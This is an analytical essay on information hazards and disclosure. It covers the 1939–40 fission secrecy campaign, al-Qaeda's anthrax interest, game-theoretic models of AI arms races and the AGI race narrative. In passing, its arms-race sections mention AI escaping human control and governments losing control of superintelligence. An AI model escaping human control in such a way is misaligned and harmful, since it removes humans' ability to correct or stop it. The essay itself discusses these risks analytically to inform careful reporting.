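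A sentence with no technical information can still cause harm if it draws attention to a neglected option, for example by calling an attack easy, ranking it above others, or complaining that nobody is guarding against it. Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start projects on long-term risks, gives the example of poisoned Tylenol capsules in its summary of forum posts on information hazards. Tampering with the painkiller had been possible for a long time, it says, but the poisonings came all at once after publicity. Writers can reduce this risk by cutting superlatives and remarks that point to neglected options, but they can remove it completely only by leaving the subject out. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg (2009) criticised scientists for publishing a dangerous method but withheld the citation, which did not weaken his argument. He explained in a note that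 he did not want to spread the information further.

A report can expose a person or place through names, addresses, descriptions of weak points, and anecdotes that only one person could have told. Removing these details works well if nothing else in the text identifies the same person or place. For a weakness in a defence, delaying publication can work better than removing the detail, which is why computer security researchers usually keep a flaw quiet until a fix is ready.

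Withholding details can also do harm, because it can delay the correction of mistakes about how dangerous something is. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, and they withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. That left few other laboratories able to study the toxin. When some of them eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

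### Szilard's campaign for silence

Physicists faced all of this in 1939. Scientists in Europe had discovered in December 1938 that a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, these could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". The leading British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

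Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs the disagreement from letters and interviews. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission quiet. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

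Szilard later recalled that he was also eager to reach Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, because Joliot-Curie and Fermi were the people most likely to look for the neutrons. On 2 February Szilard wrote to warn Joliot-Curie about bombs and to say that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

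The Columbia group had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then argued for keeping the results secret. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers.

At the end of March Szilard and his friends cabled a full proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that it would work but agreed to try.

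The French replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's results. This was partly a misunderstanding, because the Washington group had seen a different, harmless effect and the news service had wrongly treated the French discovery as confirmation of it. Szilard explained the mistake by cable, and Joliot-Curie answered that his opinion was "to publish now".

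He had better reasons to publish than the news report. He believed in open science, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. He thought a bomb was many years away, which was correct for the enormous device physicists then had in mind.

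Columbia gave up and released its papers. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, the figure Szilard had most wanted to hide. The estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was realistic. Within weeks scientists in Germany had written to two government departments, and a physicist in Britain had decided to warn his own government. Weart calls the result a disastrous failure for Szilard. But a British committee's report later helped persuade President Roosevelt to pursue a bomb, so publishing the estimate may also have helped the Allies.

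### The American papers of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists mostly kept publishing. A US government committee on uranium did nothing about secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a doctoral thesis. He also asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, sided with Szilard this time. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element, later named plutonium, that would also undergo fission. Szilard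 persuaded him to delay publication.

Then on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process Turner described but had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing to journal editors with a voluntary plan. A committee would read papers on fission before publication, release the harmless ones, and circulate the rest to a limited group. Authors would eventually get their papers published with the original dates and credit for their restraint. Within weeks, as France was falling, the plan covered all American fission research without government involvement.

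The war partly explains the difference between 1939 and 1940, but Breit's plan also required less of people. Someone with an official position ran it, and editors could enforce it. Szilard had come to see that not publishing put young physicists without a reputation at a disadvantage, and had suggested paying them compensation.

### What the silence achieved

Accounts that stop in 1939 make Leo Szilard's campaign for self-censorship look like a failure. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department history, says that self-censorship "largely collapsed" when Joliot-Curie refused. *New report* (2015), from MIRI, an institute that studies risks from AI, gives Szilard more credit. It says he kept many sensitive results out of print and seems to have encouraged others to do the same.

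Weart makes the boldest claim for the silence, writing that if Fermi had published his figure for carbon, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". German scientists made their own measurements of carbon later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart also thought Turner's paper could have given the Germans an essential clue.

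The German project had other problems, and historians disagree about which one mattered most. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, discussed explanations for why Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist, never worked out clearly how much material a bomb would need. The writer Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg knew and hid it. Others think he got it wrong, and a former assistant said he was bad at arithmetic. A third possibility is that he never tried very hard. In 1942 he asked the armaments minister for so little money that the minister concluded the physicists were not serious. A correct figure for carbon would have helped Germany build a reactor, but it would not have made the physicists more determined or brought the project more money.

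Silence also came too late to hide the general idea. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how Americans reacted to the discovery, it was "common knowledge" in 1939 that a bomb had come closer. Useful methods got out as well. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, published a paper on calculating how much material a chain reaction needs, after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists then based their own bomb calculations on it. The silence probably kept several valuable results from other countries for a time, but the evidence that it prevented Germany from building a bomb is weak.

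### Flyorov and the missing papers

The lack of new papers also revealed information. During the war Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, looked through American journals and found no new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union restart its own research. Breit's committee had let some harmless papers through, but evidently not enough to hide the gap. Because the risk came from the absence of papers, cutting sentences from individual papers could not have removed it.

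Peierls, reviewing Holloway's history for The New York Review of Books, wrote that it is not clear whether Flyorov's letter alone would have made any difference, though people often credit it with launching the Soviet bomb. Soviet spies had already obtained the British committee's report that a bomb was feasible. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, attributes Stalin's small programme of 1942–43 to both intelligence reports and pressure from his own scientists. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had urged military use of atomic energy more than a year before Flyorov, drawing mostly on research published abroad. Flyorov added the inference that somebody else was now working on military uses.

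The Soviet Union did not make the bomb a priority even after its spies had obtained the methods. The British report reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it for months, partly because the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, suspected a trap and partly because the German army was approaching. By June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviet project probably employed no more than about 1,000 people early in 1945. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, many of them mining uranium. The proof that a bomb worked can't explain the whole change, because Hiroshima also showed Stalin that a rival had one and would use it.

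### Zawahiri's message about biological weapons

Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons is the usual example of a warning that gave an enemy an idea. After the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed that they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. One file was a message to Atif, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its frequent warnings that they were easy to make.

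He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the people in Washington. Leitenberg concluded that America's "severely overheated discussion" had provoked al-Qaeda's efforts. Lewis and colleagues also say that American concern prompted the group to start its programme.

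That is more than one message can prove. Zawahiri was giving his own account of how the group became interested, to a colleague whose help he wanted. Other evidence suggests an earlier start or a different cause:

- George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the nerve gas attack that the Aum Shinrikyo cult carried out in Tokyo in 1995.
- The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, has al-Qaeda looking for nuclear material on the black market by 1992.
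- Another article from the Combating Terrorism Center says that the group expanded its chemical and biological work after moving to Afghanistan in 1996, and Leitenberg himself dates the anthrax effort from 1997.
- Sharaf-al-Din (1999) reported, weeks before the message, that defendants in an Egyptian military court had said bin Laden's followers already had biological weapons. Confessions in such a court are weak evidence, and nothing al-Qaeda later achieved supports this one.

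The message is good evidence that Western warnings made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda's leaders, though the leaders might have taken an interest in them anyway. The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 and failed. Leitenberg describes the work as "incompetent in the extreme".

That failure suggests that the claim which attracted Zawahiri, that the weapons were easy to make, was badly misleading. It was also the claim officials could most easily have left out, because they could have asked for better public health defences without saying publicly that any amateur could make the weapons.

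### Capable and less capable adversaries

Soviet physicists could work out most of the science for themselves, while al-Qaeda could not use even what it read in published books. Lewis and colleagues make this difference in capability central to deciding what to share. If the likely adversaries are few and highly capable, a writer can share an easily discovered idea fairly freely, because they probably have it already or soon will. If they are many and unskilled, even an obvious idea can be risky to publish, because many of them would never have thought of it.

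Adversaries also differ in what they can do with an idea. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, but one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. Nonlinear's summary also distinguishes bad actors from careless ones, who may try a dangerous idea without seeing the danger.

Lewis and colleagues advise caution when nobody knows how hazardous something is, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one. That is sensible for a vaccine-resistant virus, but the worst outcome of most reports about government programmes is much less severe, and applying the advice to them could justify hiding almost anything.

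### A report on a military AI programme

Suppose a writer learns that an army has built an AI system to choose missile targets, and that it performed well in trials. The likely adversaries are other states, which have their own engineers. A paragraph on how the system works would help them only if it told them something they didn't know, and an outsider rarely knows anything that specific. The main exception is a new training technique. It may fit in a few sentences, and a developer that already has the chips could use it immediately. Software flaws are another exception, because far more people could exploit them. A writer who has such details should leave them out.

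The system's existence and purpose usually matter more than other details about it. If a report says that an army has a machine that picks its own targets, other armies learn that somebody considers the idea worth paying for. If it adds that the machine worked in trials, they learn that it can be done. Naming an unusual purpose also draws attention to a use they may have neglected. Exaggeration increases these risks, so a writer should not call the system unstoppable or easy to copy without evidence.

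A report needs to be checked line by line for what it would expose. The sentence "The system has mistaken buses for launchers" describes a danger to civilians that the public has a strong claim to know about. Explaining exactly what makes a bus look like a launcher would help an enemy fool the system. A remark about what the night shift thought of the trials could identify the source, and readers would not miss it if it were cut.

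After all these cuts, the report still reveals that the programme exists and what it is for. A writer can't remove those facts because they are the news being reported.

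## Judging the effect on an arms race

News that a rival has a secret AI programme can do harm even if nobody copies anything from it. A government that reads the news may speed up its own work and skip tests, which makes an accident more likely. This harm depends on what officials decide, so it is harder to judge than the harm from a leaked method. News about a rival can also calm a race if it shows that the rival is far behind or not racing. Two formal models help to separate these cases.

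### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
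4. The winner's AI works properly with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ determines how much skill matters. When µ is small, a mediocre team can win by being reckless.

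Armstrong and colleagues then found the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own choice (a Nash equilibrium). The answer depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, all *n* teams choose a safety level of µ/(*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Strong teams take care and weak ones gamble.
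- If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins with a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it were any more careful, it would be worth the second team's while to cut precautions and overtake it.

Safety cannot exceed 1, so a team takes every precaution whenever its formula gives a higher number.

Suppose two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.7 and 0.5. The stronger team wins with a score of 0.7 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 30 percent. Then suppose a newspaper publishes both capabilities. The weaker team sees that it is only 0.4 behind and drops all its precautions, which raises its score to 1.0. To stay level, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster doubles to 60 percent.

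If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.4 instead, publication helps. The leader sees that nobody can catch it and takes every precaution.

| Capabilities | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.0 | 30% | 60% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

The risk in this example is zero if laboratories have no information at all, but no writer can remove what a laboratory already knows about its own strength. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to having no information, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now have years of experience in turning computing power into better performance, so the useful comparison is between the two columns of the table.

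In their abstract and conclusion, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that more information increases the danger, and called this an information hazard. Their formulas give an exception, which they mention in the body of the paper. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 1, the average risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each also knows the other's. The paper therefore does not support a general rule that secrecy is safer.

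### Adding luck

In that model even a tiny lead guarantees victory, which is rarely true of research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck in a race between two states. The race's "decisiveness", *m*, sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)). With a lead of 0.2, its chance of winning is 55 percent if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier one.

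If publication shows states that they are far apart, they compete less, but if it shows that they are close, they cut safety to get ahead. The second effect is strong only in a decisive race, because a small lead is not worth much risk if luck will probably determine the winner. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. The difference can be very small. With the same settings, if any lead guarantees victory, the risk is about 49 percent whether or not the information is public.

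In these models, disclosure raises the risk when hostile rivals learn that they are nearly level and believe that a small lead will decide the outcome. It lowers the risk when they learn that one is far ahead, or when the outcome still depends largely on luck, as it often does early in a technology's development. In a related result, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

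### How far the models fit military AI

Both models fit an all-out race to AGI better than the AI that armies use now. They assume a disaster would be equally bad for everyone, which is reasonable if an AI escapes human control. But if a targeting system mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, it kills the people on the bus and leaves the rival country unharmed.

Both models also have a single winner. Lawfare pointed out that the space race had "a clear flag-on-the-Moon moment" and that AI has no such endpoint. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) describes a competition spread over many domains, from language models to control of computing infrastructure. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves expect states to cut few corners when competing over something like a new fighter jet, because coming second does them little harm. The same is probably true of most military AI.

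AGI may be different, because AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes that possibility seriously but also cites analysts who think espionage would soon wipe out any advantage. For a decision about publishing, officials' beliefs about this matter more than who is right, because those beliefs determine how much safety they will give up.

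Emery-Xu and colleagues' extension of the second model does fit AI well. In it, the eventual loser can also run dangerous tests, as several AI developers now might. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so each is less careful and the overall risk goes up.

Both models assume the race is already under way, which is their most serious gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they take each state's entry as given, yet a report of a secret programme might do most of its damage by persuading a government to enter. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the contest for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, good evidence that a rival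 is holding back is very valuable, and a false report that it is racing could start a race that neither side wanted.

In the models, public information is also complete and correct. Joe Webster's conjecture about Beijing Military City does not indicate how advanced a hidden programme would be, so nobody could learn from it that China was far behind. It could make an American official more afraid but could not have the calming effect found in the models.

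### The missile gap

The best-known case of a mistaken belief about a rival's progress is the "missile gap". The Soviet Union made rapid progress in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and space flight from the summer of 1957, and it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In December 1957 a US National Intelligence Estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototype ICBMs by mid-1959 at the latest. By August 1958 another estimate projected that it could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

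A spy satellite first returned photographs in August 1960, but Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that only a mission in late 1961 proved conclusively how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the count that year at 4 Soviet missiles and 40 American ones.

CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. It names public comparisons of estimated Soviet programmes with planned American ones as one cause. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The agency was defending itself, and British analysts with much the same raw intelligence had estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately. But the point about comparisons is a good one, because people were comparing the most the Soviet Union might build with what the United States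 had decided to build. A writer makes the same mistake by comparing what China could have in 2028 with what American companies have already announced.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see the episode as an example of how private information can feed a race. Khrushchev wanted the Americans to give up, but he offered no proof of the lead he claimed, and the United States built as fast as it could because it thought it was losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing what it really had.

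That explains how the build-up began better than how it continued. On their figures, the United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965, so nearly all the growth came after Washington knew its estimate had been too high. Correcting an overestimate evidently does not cancel the contracts or end the politics that grew up around it. The model also concerns how carefully states build a new technology, which missile totals do little to measure.

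The paper uses Sputnik as its example of the opposite case, in which rivals learn publicly that they are close. President Eisenhower made the speed of America's own satellite programme a priority only after the launch, and the United States put up a satellite four months later. The paper's example of a case in which publicity did not start a race is South Africa, which secretly built nuclear weapons from the 1970s. Its table lists South Africa as close behind a capable leader, a description that fits poorly with a country that had six bombs at most. The cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is correct.

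### The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal is the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) and includes long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. The list's definition of AGI covers systems "as good as" people but also requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so it is unclear when anyone would have won the race.

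One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* pointed out that the commission's full 793-page report gave no evidence for this. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. That doesn't show Helberg was wrong, but a commission asking for a new Manhattan Project had every reason to include its best evidence.

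Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, defended the proposal in an interview with Axios (2025). He said the United States should assume that China's progress could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought. The commission's vice-chair, Randall Schriver, was more worried about complacency. Their concern was understandable, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just surprised many Americans with a strong model. But no evidence can reassure someone who always assumes a hidden lead, and much the same reasoning had earlier led people to believe in missiles in Siberia that did not exist.

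A claim about a secret AGI programme has already been used to seek government funding. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* reports that when they asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." An official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) repeats the story, but both articles rely on the New Yorker's reporting.

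### Criticism of race rhetoric

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who found little evidence of a central Chinese drive for AGI, considers the story of the race dangerous in itself. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he wrote that the idea of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", which Rendall and colleagues quote. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that many of those who promote this one stand to gain from investment or looser regulation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the core of this argument at length. Ó hÉigeartaigh made the case more briefly in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025).

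He calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. If American officials act as though China is racing, Chinese officials may decide that they have to race. In 2018, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* raised the risks of the narrative separately from those of an actual race. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises essays from another Cambridge project that make a similar argument.

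The clearest evidence of harm so far comes from US domestic politics. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes a campaign against a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces the same argument across both American parties. So news of a Chinese programme can weaken US safety rules before anyone in China reacts to the news.

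The effect on China is harder to establish. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained about the opening line of the US AI Action Plan, which says that the United States is in a race for global dominance. The participant said the line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, though that person was in a position to know.

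Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument has limits. A claim can be true even if companies profit from it, and some people who make this claim sincerely believe it. Published plans also can't rule out a secret programme, so "unproven" would be a safer word than "fiction".

### The costs of silence and of underestimating a rival

Governments cannot negotiate limits on a programme they don't know about. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons but ran a huge secret programme to develop them anyway, partly in closed cities that most maps left out. An anthrax leak from one of its facilities killed people in Sverdlovsk. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that any agreement to restrict it would depend on whether states could verify it. Someone who keeps quiet about a real programme to avoid provoking a race may also be preventing a negotiated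 agreement, the only peaceful way to stop it.

Withholding a report may only postpone the alarm it would cause. The United States underestimated Soviet progress before Sputnik, and surprise was part of the reason it reacted so strongly. Earlier, less dramatic reports might have led to a steadier response, although this can't be tested. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the research organisation RAND, asks whether the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. If it is, accurate reporting helps by shortening that period.

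The first atomic bomb is the strongest case for overestimating a rival. American scientists hurried because they feared Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb." But he didn't know, and a Nazi bomb would have been catastrophic, so assuming the worst was reasonable.

That reasoning only partly applies to AGI. The United States could control the bomb once it had one. Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it extremely dangerous, because a government in a hurry may lose control of what it builds or provoke a war before it finishes. In either case, coming first would not protect it. This objection is much weaker for an ordinary military system, where underestimating a rival may well be the worse mistake.

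### What a writer can control

A writer decides how close a programme sounds to success, and both models depend heavily on that impression. In a different model, which Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the expected time until a state finishes arming predicts preventive war better than the fact that it is arming. So a writer needs more evidence to give a completion date than to say that the programme exists. If two engineers say the system passed one trial and needs at least two more years of testing, the post should give both facts together. It should not say "China is about to deploy", which is more frightening and isn't what the engineers said.

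Evidence that a rival is behind should be as prominent as evidence that it is ahead. A writer can report that a programme has missed its deadlines without saying which component keeps failing. Claims that a rival has abandoned safety testing need particular care, because in the arms-race models recklessness on one side makes the other less careful. If nobody knows what tests the rival runs, the writer should say so.

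The word "race" implies a finish line and a rival trying to reach it first, and for most military AI a writer can't establish either. The evidence usually supports only a claim like "China has a programme to do this". Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger, because states that expect a decisive race take more risks. Their example was the excitement over language models, at a time when the experts they cited thought human-level AI was decades away. Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect it within ten years, so the example is less convincing now. A writer who plays down real progress to keep people calm could be just as wrong as one who exaggerates it.

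The headline needs to state the uncertainty too, because it may be all that people repeat. "Analyst suggests Chinese command complex could hide AI data centre; no direct evidence found" is clumsy, but a congressional aide who reads nothing else will still understand that the data centre is only a possibility.

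## Finding out what is already known

Before publishing a sensitive fact, a writer needs to find out its prior availability, meaning how far people already knew it, could find it or had put it together. The marginal effect of a post depends largely on this. Marginal effect means the difference the post makes compared with what would have happened without it. People who want to publish something sensitive often say that it is already public, and if they are right, publishing does little extra harm, because anyone who might misuse the information could have had it anyway. But people use "public" both for a story on every front page and for a line in a technical report that nobody has opened in twenty years.

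### A ladder of prior availability

| Level | What it means | What a new post could still add |
|---|---|---|
| Derivable by an expert | Nobody has published it, but a capable person could work it out | The answer, without the work |
| Published but obscure | It is in a document that few people would think to open | Where to look |
| Findable by search | Anyone who asks the right question will find it quickly | The idea of asking |
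| Assembled in one place | Someone has already put the pieces together | Attention |
| Widely discussed | Newspapers or popular forums have covered it | Very little, unless the writer can confirm it |
| Known to the adversary in question | The government or group that might misuse it already has it | Nothing for that adversary, though others may learn it |

How widely something is known doesn't always show whether an adversary knows it. Soviet intelligence knew about the American plutonium bomb through Klaus Fuchs when almost no American citizen did. A government can also miss something that foreign newspapers have discussed for weeks. So a writer has to check separately what the adversary knows.

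Suppose a blogger finds a Chinese procurement notice for cooling equipment, a job advertisement for chip engineers and a satellite photograph of a new building, and concludes that the army is putting an AI data centre there. Each of the three facts is published but obscure. The conclusion is only derivable, meaning that someone could work it out from those facts but nobody else has yet done so. The blogger would be wrong to say "it's all public", because the conclusion is the main thing the post would add.

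To place the conclusion on the ladder, the blogger should search for it starting from a question an adversary might ask and using only words the adversary would know. If the search works only with the name of the building contractor, it shows only that people who already know the contractor can find the site. It also helps to repeat the search in the adversary's language, count copied articles only once, and write down how long the search takes, since that is roughly how much time the post would save someone else.

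Skill matters as much as time. In one online debate about withholding information, a participant argued that biology courses have taught the relevant methods for decades, and saw no meaningful difference between teaching them and advertising that people could make a pandemic virus at home. Another estimated that someone with school biology, $10,000 and six months would today have about zero chance of making a measles strain that defeats the vaccine. A guide that raised the chances to 90 percent would be a catastrophe even if every fact in it came from a textbook.

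### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 an American court considered the "already public" defence. The Progressive, a left-wing monthly, had commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he studied public sources, visited weapons plants and interviewed government employees, usually telling them who he was, and pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and had never had access to classified weapons documents, though someone may have let classified ideas slip.

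Morland and his editor hoped that people would argue more about the bomb if it were less mysterious. Nine young physicists had tried something similar. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the manuscript they wrote to show that scientific secrecy was futile, which quickly became a test of how freely Americans could discuss nuclear matters.

A graduate student reviewing Morland's draft showed it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens had challenged his students for years to produce a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded. He urged the magazine not to publish, and when the editors dismissed the suggestion, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons plants. The editors later sent the department a final draft themselves and refused to withdraw it, and the government went to court in March 1979.

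Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order, remarking that he would "think long and hard" before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act applied even if Morland had worked everything out himself. It also said the Pentagon Papers decision did not apply, because those papers covered past events, while the hydrogen bomb was a weapon in service.

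The magazine's lawyers replied that the information was in the public domain. Theodore Postol, who worked at Argonne National Laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopaedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. That seems to conflict with the failure of Rathjens's students, though they may not have been physicists. Postol was also comparing Teller's article with one that gave the answer, and clues are much easier to recognise when you already know the answer. Any expert who calls something "obvious from the literature" may be making the same mistake.

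Warren granted a preliminary injunction at the end of March. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The magazine had few allies, even in the press. The Washington Post told the magazine to "forget about publishing it", and Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, told Morland that weapon designs should stay secret.

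During the six months of the injunction, similar material kept turning up elsewhere. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The government said that it had declassified the report by accident, and Warren ruled that an accident did not put it in the public domain. His ruling may have been legally correct, but it is a poor guide to whether the information was available, because anyone who took the report off the shelf could have read it. The report was published but obscure, and the researcher looked for it because of the lawsuit.

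In April a group of Argonne scientists complained in a letter to a senator that the government's sworn statements had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. A student newspaper at Berkeley printed the letter in June despite a court order. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote to another senator about how much he had deduced from public material, including a design of his own. Morland's design, which Hansen had not seen, was better. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published Hansen's letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case as moot. Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

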